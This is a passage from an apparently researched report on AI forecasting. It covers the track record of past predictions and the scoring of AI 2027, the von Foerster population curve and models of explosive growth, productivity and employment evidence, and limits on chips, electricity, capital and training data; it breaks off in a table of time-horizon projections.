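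They also tested the Maes–Garreau law, according to which people expect AI to arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed the law in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau. Individual cases can make it look convincing. Vinge, for example, was 48 when he gave his thirty-year forecast, and he died in March 2024, a few months after it ran out.

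The wider data do not support the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which covers the same collection, reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and waiting time, which is practically zero. If the law were true, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a forecaster of 30 would expect to wait decades longer than one of 70. Forecasters do not adjust the date to their own age, though they may still prefer dates they might live to see.

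Armstrong and Sotala also wrongly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, a claim that journalists and critics of AI often repeated. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in how they had built and read a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title, explaining that there had been a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant. Grace could find the error only because the two had published their data. The cluster of 34 predictions doesn't depend on who counts as an expert.

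The collection also overrepresents optimists. AI Impacts found that people who make public statements predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014. He surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980, but the collection seems to count his whole survey as one prediction. The reputation of early AI researchers for wild optimism therefore comes partly from the few who made public predictions.

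Armstrong and Sotala gave a more general reason for distrusting dates. Experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts human-level AI 20 years ahead gets no such feedback. They also distinguished "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, as Moore's law showed for decades, but insight is not. One of their examples of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not imminent because the problem had been open for so long. If the proof that Claude and Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 is correct, the solution came 14 years after Armstrong and Sotala's paper.

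### When forecasters expected too little

Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked much sooner, and several were far too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems for school pupils. The forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%. A year before these forecasts, few people had expected language models to do mathematics at all.

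The Forecasting Research Institute has a larger set of resolved forecasts from a tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions, and in a 2025 review the institute compared their answers with the results on four AI tests. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The largest surprise was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by the end of 2025, with a median date of 2035. Experts had given it 8.6%, with a median date of 2030.

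One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was badly calibrated, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases. But all four forecasts missed in the same direction. This is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because the same improvement in language models raised the scores on all four tests. The experts did better here, but that doesn't show they would be better at predicting when AGI will arrive, a question on which forecasters get no comparable feedback.

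Forecasters also overestimated some results. In a survey in early 2025, respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, would be 88% by the end of the year. The best system reached 81%. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses cases in which forecasters overshot, but argues that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much because of these cases.

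Epoch AI also explains why errors in forecasting test scores don't translate directly into errors in forecasting AGI. People who expected machines to do all human work before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected it later. But someone who thinks the tests measure the wrong things can expect rapid gains on them and still give a late date for AGI, and a surprisingly high score would give that person little reason to change the date.

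Progress was again faster than expected in the most recent surprises. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's findings at Anthropic imply a factor of about 1.7. That estimate is uncertain, so it is weaker evidence of a forecasting error than an olympiad medal is.

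### Scoring AI 2027

In 2021, before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten describes it as remarkably accurate but lists several errors. Two events came sooner than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

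This record gave *AI 2027* much of its authority. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measure a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario's leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI, worth $300 billion at publication, reached $500 billion in October, after about six months, so the pace was roughly a third.

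| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Time horizon at 80% success | As on the published graph | 0.66 times the pace |
| Time horizon at 80% success | As in a typical run of the forecasting model | 1.04 times the pace |

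The last two rows differ because the team's original published graph contained an error. AI kept up with the scenario when measured against a correct run of the same model.

The team averaged the results by category, which gave 58% to 66%, or "roughly 65%". Averaging all 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The team rejected this method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which it considered a poor guide to what AI can do. The choice is reasonable, but it changes the headline figure by at least as much as most disagreements about the evidence do.

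A changed starting point can distort the pace as well. The measure that did worst, at 17%, was how much AI speeds up software research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that the team had mostly revised its estimate of the initial speed-up. Suppose forecasters believe that AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast and predict 1.6 times a year later. They then find that the original figure was 1.1 and the new one is 1.4. The gain is 0.3, as predicted, but measured from their old starting point it is only 0.1, a third of the predicted pace.

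The team also judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule, though it admits that some were easy. As with Kurzweil, the forecasters were assessing their own predictions. They did record misses; for example, they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later estimated the gap between the top American companies at two months at most.

Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would have delayed its takeoff, set in 2027, to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the team estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. It later raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. In November, they calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

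The November figure covers one quantity at one company, so it does not invalidate the earlier grades. Naam compares the scenario with OpenAI's and Google's records of real research tasks, and finds that AI is far behind the scenario's curve and falling further behind. Both comparisons can be correct, because his data measure what AI can finish alone.

A pace below 1 also doesn't mean the forecast failed. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, described it as roughly an 80th-percentile case, meaning the team thought there was only about a 20% chance of events moving that fast. Events should usually move more slowly than in such a scenario, and 65% to 90% of its pace is still very fast.

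### What past failures imply about the future

The failure of Simon, Good and Vinge's forecasts rules out human-level AI by the dates that have passed, but it is very little evidence about later dates. Critics often cite it as a reason to think that human-level AI will never come, yet these forecasts would be just as wrong if it arrived in 2035, in 2135 or never. Simon and Newell's chess forecast had been wrong for 29 years when Deep Blue won, and the long delay was no evidence that a computer could not beat the champion.

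The failures are better evidence against particular methods. Simon had no measured trend for general ability, and Kurzweil relied on a hardware curve that had stopped matching prices. Even a curve that fits the past well can mislead. A 1960 forecast extended such a curve and concluded that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Today's forecasters have much better data on AI itself, and that is a good reason to take them more seriously than their predecessors. But they still have to guess how test results translate into general ability, and nobody has yet been able to check that guess against outcomes.

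Sceptics need the same caution about their own dates. In 2022, some forecasters expected AI to win an olympiad gold medal in 2035. It reached that standard in 2025, so they were wrong by ten years on a clearly defined question that was settled only three years later. AGI has no settled definition or comparable test, so a forecast of 2050 may be just as unreliable as one of 2027.

Forecasts can also shift by years in a short time. According to Zvi, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 until METR's report appeared, when it moved to 2027. His August forecast for the automated coder, an earlier milestone, gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070. That 43-year range shows how uncertain he was better than his median of January 2030 does.

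## Economic growth, productivity and employment data

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion. Their curve described a feedback loop that stopped working because of a factor the curve left out. The forecast still matters for the debate about AI because a similar loop might drive an intelligence explosion.

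### A population curve that reached infinity

The three researchers worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with hazards and grow faster.

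They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The method of least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared distance from the data, gave

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is the population and τ (tau) is the number of years left until November 2026. Each time τ halves, the population roughly doubles. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was only about 7%. The table continues the comparison, using the figures in Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, up to 1990 and United Nations estimates after that.

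| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

The curve predicted population well for three decades after publication. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of it in 1994. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year, whereas the curve implied a rate that kept rising. The problem showed up in the population total only some thirty years later. Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date a margin of 5.5 years either way, which covered the scatter of the data around the curve but not the chance that the curve itself was wrong.

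### Why the curve fitted and why it broke

The economist Michael Kremer explained the pattern with a model in three steps:

1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions.
2. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the total population.
3. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making them richer, so the population grew in step with technology.

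Together these steps make the population's growth rate proportional to its size. Kremer tested this on data going back a million years and found that each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. The population was growing by 0.6% a year in 1800, when it was 900 million, and by 2% in 1960, when it was 3 billion. The oldest figures come from archaeological evidence and are very rough. But Kremer also found that among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people developed technology faster, which supports the model without relying on the long-run population data.

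The same model explains the end of the acceleration. Technology eventually advanced faster than the population could grow, so incomes rose. Poor families tend to have more surviving children as their income rises, but above a certain income they have fewer. Had the old pattern continued, the 1990 population of 5.3 billion would have grown by about 2.8% a year. The actual rate in the 1990s was about half that.

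Von Foerster and colleagues wanted governments to reduce the average family to a little over two children. The world average has since fallen to about that level, mostly without compulsion and without the mass starvation that many of their contemporaries feared.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown as the cancellation of a singularity. Richer societies stopped turning their wealth into more people, and therefore into more researchers. AI could restore the link between wealth and researchers, because a company with more money can buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them. The growth equation used for AI research has the same structure, with AI systems in place of people. Kremer's history makes such a feedback loop more plausible, since something like it seems to have operated for thousands of years. It also shows that a change in one link can weaken such a loop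 long before it reaches any physical limit.

### The case for explosive growth

Explosive economic growth of 30% a year would multiply world output by about 190 in 20 years. Growth of 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, would multiply it by 1.8 over the same period.

The argument that AI could produce such growth starts from a limit on ordinary investment. A company that doubles its machines but not its staff usually gets much less than twice the output, because there are too few people to run the machines. AI labour would remove this limit if it could do all the work. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes this as a shift from an economy where human intelligence is the bottleneck to one where intelligence is easy to reproduce.

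Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000, including its share of a data centre, and earns $60,000 a year after running costs and wear. If the owners spend half of the earnings on more machine workers, the workforce and output both grow by 30% a year, even if no machine becomes cleverer. If the machines become cheaper or more capable, the growth rate rises each year.

The example assumes that machines can do every job needed to build and run more machines, including mining, construction and repairs. It also assumes that each machine still earns as much when there are a thousand times as many. Both assumptions could fail if some of the work remains slow.

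### How slow tasks limit growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), building on the economist William Baumol's observation that some activities hardly become more productive. A string quartet still needs four players, as it did in Mozart's time. When other activities become much cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money and working time on the ones that do not, so growth eventually depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

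To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that 80% of all work becomes 30% more productive every year, while the other 20% improves by only 1%. People need the results of both kinds of work in fixed proportions, as a hospital needs both diagnoses and nursing care. The total amount of labour stays the same, and workers move to wherever they are needed.

| Year | Output (start = 1) | Growth over the following year | Share of labour in the slow tasks |
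|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 23% | 20% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 15% | 47% |
| 10 | 4.2 | 7% | 76% |
| 20 | 5.9 | 1.6% | 97% |
| 30 | 6.7 | 1% | Almost 100% |

After 20 years, productivity in the fast tasks is 190 times as high as at the start, but output has risen only about sixfold. Growth begins near the explosive range and then fades, even though technology never slows down. A sixfold rise in 20 years would still mean average growth of more than 9% a year. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a lasting explosion than to a period of very fast growth.

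This result assumes that the slow fifth of the work stays slow. If AI also learned to do nine tenths of that fifth, only 2% of the original work would remain slow, and output could rise about ten times as much before growth faded. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can stay steady if automation takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If machines eventually do everything, growth in their model can accelerate without limit.

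*Data-Driven Automation (2026)* models an economy in which machines learn from data that accumulate and never wear out, though additional data bring diminishing returns. Firms also invest part of their output in new capital. Once machines are productive enough, they can fully replace people within each task, and output then becomes infinite in finite time, even if different tasks complement one another. Whether machines can fully replace people in real tasks is an empirical question. Software has few obvious tasks that machines could never take over, but patients may go on wanting a human nurse, and no existing machine can reliably rewire an old house.

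### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs in American data of an economic singularity, which he defined as the point at which growth passes 20% a year. In his model, whether growth accelerates depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If they are good substitutes, businesses devote a growing share of their spending to them as they become cheaper, and growth accelerates. If they are poor substitutes, businesses spend less on computing as it becomes cheaper, until even a large improvement hardly affects total output.

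Nordhaus also examined consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. People tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on goods whose prices fell fastest. This is Baumol's effect, but it slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus's six tests of production gave three negative results, one ambiguous and two weakly positive. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) continues some of these tests and explains why the lab dropped the others. The table compares his results with the lab's update of 1 July 2026.

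| What the test measures | Nordhaus's result | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, because timely estimates are hard to make |
| Whether productivity growth is rising | Negative | No break from recent levels |
| Whether owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Whether capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because a boom could move the ratio either way |
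| Whether computers and software are a rising share of capital | Positive | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Whether official figures miss productivity gains from computing | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Even the positive results pointed to a distant event. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20% when about 80% of income went to capital. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share of American income would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Computers and software would take more than a century to reach a similar share of total capital. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion in the final version, published in a journal in 2021.

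The tests are limited because Nordhaus assumed that computing improves at a steady rate. In his simulation, computing improved by 10% a year and computers were fairly good substitutes for labour, yet growth became extremely fast only after about 70 years. An intelligence explosion might come with less warning, because the model does not include AI speeding up AI research.

The lab, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson directs, now tracks 12 indicators. For July 2026 it classed two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and concluded that there was "no decisive evidence". The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Growth in output, output per hour and overall efficiency were all neutral.

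The lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level and its past variation. An indicator counts as mild evidence if it lies in the top 20% of the expected range and as strong evidence if it lies in the top 5%. A trend that began long before modern AI can therefore be rated strong just by continuing, and the lab says both of its strong indicators continue such trends. Nordhaus noted that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the rise in capital's share. By chance alone, two or three of the 12 indicators would probably reach at least the mild category. Six did, but several of them measure closely related things, such as different kinds of spending on software and computers.

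Interest rates could signal rapid growth earlier than output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand higher interest before the growth arrives. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab changed its rating of the ten-year real interest rate from neutral in an earlier version of the tracker to mild in the July version. Government borrowing and central bank policy also affect this rate, so the change is only weak evidence of what investors expect from AI.

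### Acemoglu's estimate and what came after it

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on the economy dates from 2024. Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics that year, calculated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

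- AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years.
- AI would cut the cost of each such task by about 14%.

The product of 0.20, 0.23 and 0.144 is 0.0066, or 0.66%. The method is sound for small changes, but the numbers are based on the AI of that time. The figure for cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots and similar tools, on tasks such as writing and customer support. AI systems can now complete much longer tasks.

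All three numbers may therefore be too low today. If AI affected half of all tasks, firms used it for half of those, and it cut the cost of those tasks by half, the gain would be 12.5% over ten years, or about 1.2% a year. That would roughly double recent US productivity growth but still be far below explosive growth. Growth near 30% a year would require something that Acemoglu's calculation leaves out, such as machines that build more machines or AI that speeds up research in general.

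The first data that might show a larger effect come from 2025. Fortune (2026) reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% that year, nearly double the average of 1.4% over the previous decade. At 2.7% a year, output per hour would double in 26 years, compared with 50 years at 1.4%. Brynjolfsson thinks companies spent several years investing in AI and reorganising their work, and are now beginning to see the results, but he cautioned that several more periods of such growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

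*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, disputes the optimistic reading of recent productivity growth. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it can rise because output grows quickly or because people work less. It grows by about 2.7% if output rises by 5% and hours by 2.2%, but also if output rises by only 2% and hours fall by 0.7%. CSIS argues that the computer boom of the late 1990s followed the first pattern, with output growing by about 5% a year, while recent growth looks more like 2009, when employers cut jobs after the financial crisis.

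This is a good reason not to treat the 2025 figure as proof of an AI boom. AI may still have contributed, because a firm that uses it to produce the same output with fewer staff would also raise productivity by cutting hours. The tracker from Brynjolfsson's own lab, which averages over a year and compares the result with a longer history, showed nothing unusual in labour productivity by July 2026. Productivity may have begun to rise faster, but nobody has shown that AI is the main cause.

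### Young workers and software releases

More detailed data could reveal effects that don't show up in national totals. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied employment in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, first published in 2025. The regularly updated version uses anonymised records from the payroll company ADP and compares occupations by how much AI could affect them, according to Pulse 2.0's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform*. In an August 2026 update, the economists found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

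The 19% gap is measured relative to a comparison group, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 19% of these jobs. If employment rose by 23% in the comparison group and stayed flat in the exposed jobs, the gap would be about 19% even without any dismissals. Employers can also create such a gap by hiring fewer beginners while keeping their experienced staff. The update's title, which begins "No Widespread Displacement", fits this explanation.

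Wu, by contrast, found no measurable effect of AI on employment. A null result can mean that there is no effect, or that it is too small or too concentrated for the method to detect. If young people in the most exposed jobs made up 2% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 0.4%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. The two findings are harder to reconcile if both studies cover the same workers. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also in the technology industry, which hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The gap for young workers is a warning sign, but there is not yet firm evidence that AI caused it.

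Software should show the effects of AI early, because programmers adopted AI tools before most other professions did. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured several stages of software production. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase correspondingly.

The slow-task argument can account for such numbers. A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much code. If coding made up 36% of the work behind each release and the rest took as long as before, coding 2.8 times as fast would yield 1.3 times as many releases. The other 64% might include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and dealing with users. This is only a rough check, because the 180% is the upper end of the measured range and some of the extra code may be of little use.

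The downloads suggest a further limit outside the software industry, which is the time people have to try new programs. More releases may therefore partly compete for the same users. Downloads measure value imperfectly, since a release can fix a serious fault without attracting new users.

### How much warning the data would give

National statistics can be used to test the claim that an economic transformation is already under way. If machines were doing most of the work and output were growing by 20% or 30% a year, no plausible measurement error could hide it, and the growth would also show up in electricity use, wages, profits and tax receipts. None of this had happened by the middle of 2026, although some executives say the singularity began that year. In an earlier version of the tracker, Phil Trammell of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab wrote that there was still little sign of rapid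 automation in the data.

The same data are much less useful for forecasting the 2030s or 2040s. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and its contribution doubles every year. In the fourth year it adds 0.8 points, which economists could still mistake for a good year. In the ninth it adds 25.6 points. Explosive growth would follow the first visible effect by only four or five years. If the contribution doubled every five years instead, the gap would be more than 20 years. Nordhaus expected clear warnings long before any singularity, which is reasonable if the contribution doubles every five years but not if it doubles every year.

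An intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies would also barely show in these data until other firms used the results. Twelve days after the tracker's July update, Brynjolfsson and other economists published a statement on AI's potential economic effects. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that the signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. This warning is consistent with the tracker's indicators showing no decisive change so far, because it concerns the possible effects of more powerful AI.

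## Chips, electricity, money and deliberate pauses

AI has improved partly because developers use far more chips, electricity, money and data every year. None of these inputs can keep growing at recent rates for 20 or 30 years, so the forecasts depend on when growth slows and how capable AI has become by then. Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have also deliberately held back their own training.

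### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 3,125, compared with 1,024 at fourfold growth and 7,776 at sixfold.

Every input to training compute is growing more slowly. The table extends each input's recent growth by five years. The electricity figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), and the capital spending figure, which covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The rest are from Epoch AI.

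| Input | Growth per year | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5-fold | 3,125 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 1,024 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 380 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 98 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | 64 |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 1.84-fold | 21 |
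| Electricity use of all data centres | 1.17-fold | 2.2 |

Training compute can outgrow the chip supply only while developers use a growing share of the world's chips for a single run. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a size, that of xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). About 145,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that in 100 days, running at 40% of their top speed. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026, so such a run would occupy about 1% of them. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the chip supply 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and passes 100% in less than seven years. Fivefold growth therefore has to end by the early 2030s, unless chip production speeds up or training runs become much longer.

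Developers have some room to expand before then. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. They could multiply their compute by three to five by taking over the rest, but only once.

Growth in chip supply has already slowed from its sixfold annual rate in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, so the industry as a whole has not reached a ceiling.

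Memory is a narrower bottleneck. AI chips need a fast type of memory that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make in large quantities. SK Hynix reported in October 2025 that customers had already booked its entire memory output for 2026. New factories take years to build, so a shortage can hold back AI for several years, but high prices give manufacturers a strong reason to expand.

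### Money

The four companies in the table spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their combined planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion.

They can no longer increase this spending much out of their own income. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) puts their capital spending in the first nine months of the year at $496.7 billion, nearly all of the $498 billion that their operations brought in. A year earlier, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they invested. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter. It was Meta's first quarter of negative free cash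 flow since it went public in 2012.

More growth therefore requires debt, new shares or much higher revenue. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and that Bank of America estimates capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. That is about 60% more than the four companies plan for 2026, so even this high estimate implies slower growth than in 2026. If spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would reach about $8.4 trillion in 2030. That is more than a quarter of the present American economy, and nobody could finance it unless AI had already made the economy much larger.

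Investors have become less patient. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that shares in Google's parent company fell almost 13% in a day, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Microsoft's problem was supply. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded it, and that the company had spent less than analysts predicted partly because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

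### Electricity and building time

The IEA estimates that all data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025. It projects about 945 for 2030, a little under 3% of the world's electricity. Power companies can generate that much, but delivering several gigawatts to one place is much harder.

Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to the Longterm Wiki. A three-month run at 16 gigawatts would use 35 terawatt-hours, less than 4% of the projected total for data centres, but it would need the output of about 16 large nuclear reactors while it lasted.

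In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, 2 million chips and $200 billion, and that power would be the most likely obstacle (PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*). The largest data centres now draw around 1 gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At this pace a site would reach 9 gigawatts in spring 2029, about a year earlier than projected.

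The pace may not last, because grids expand slowly. The IEA estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that a fifth of planned data-centre projects could face delays. Developers can build gas turbines beside a data centre, but there are waiting lists for turbines.

Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If a company waits to see what one data centre achieves before it pays for another ten times as large, its compute can grow at most 4.6-fold a year when construction takes a year and a half, and 1.8-fold when it takes four years. Companies have avoided this slowdown so far by ordering the next site before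 they know how well the last one works, which requires investors to keep funding them without that evidence.

### Whether scaling can continue to 2030

The most thorough study of these limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* from 2024. It examined power, chip production, training data and the "latency wall", a speed limit that arises because chips working together have to wait for one another's results. Epoch concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 needed, a jump similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, as The Decoder points out.

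The study supports less growth than its optimistic conclusion suggests. The training run it considered feasible by the end of 2030, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, is 400 times as large as Grok 4's. Reaching that size from Grok 4's release in July 2025 would require compute to grow only threefold a year. If compute instead grew fivefold a year for five years, the resulting run would need nearly eight times as much compute as the study considered feasible.

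Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in *AI in 2030*, published in 2025. It judged that the main trends could feasibly continue until 2030, and that the most likely causes of a break were a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress.

Human-written text will probably run short sooner. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. A common rule of thumb is that the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year if compute grows fivefold. A developer starting from 36 trillion tokens would then need the whole stock around the end of 2027, which is close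 to the 2028 date that Chan and colleagues cite. Developers could continue training larger models by reusing text several times and generating their own data, but each increase in compute might then improve the models less.

### If growth slows after 2027

In February 2026 Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" rather than in 2026 (*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*). One of his reasons is that reinforcement learning improves only those abilities where a computer can check the answer. Another is the amount of compute needed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving an AI model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, a millionfold increase would take 8.6 years.

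The size of the error is a poor guide to usefulness, though, because time horizons have grown from minutes to days in a few years while the error has fallen much less. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic in 2026 doesn't refute Ord's forecast either, because that forecast starts in 2027.

The opposing view is that better algorithms and chips would keep AI improving even if spending stopped growing. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware improves 1.4-fold. Together, these gains would multiply effective compute by 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. Training compute now grows fivefold a year, which, combined with the same algorithmic gains, gives a tenfold increase in about ten months. Progress would therefore continue at roughly half its present rate.

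But algorithms may improve quickly only because researchers have ever more compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes this dependence, so in its model halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. As a partial test, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In both, time horizon rises with training compute, as the theory predicts. This supports the link between compute and ability but does not test whether algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth slowed.

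The table shows how much this question matters. It estimates when AI could complete a task that takes a person 2,000 hours, or one working year, starting from a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and a doubling time of four months. The two slowdowns begin immediately, earlier than Ord expects.

| Assumption | Doubling time | AI completes a year-long task |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing fivefold a year | 4 months | August 2028 |
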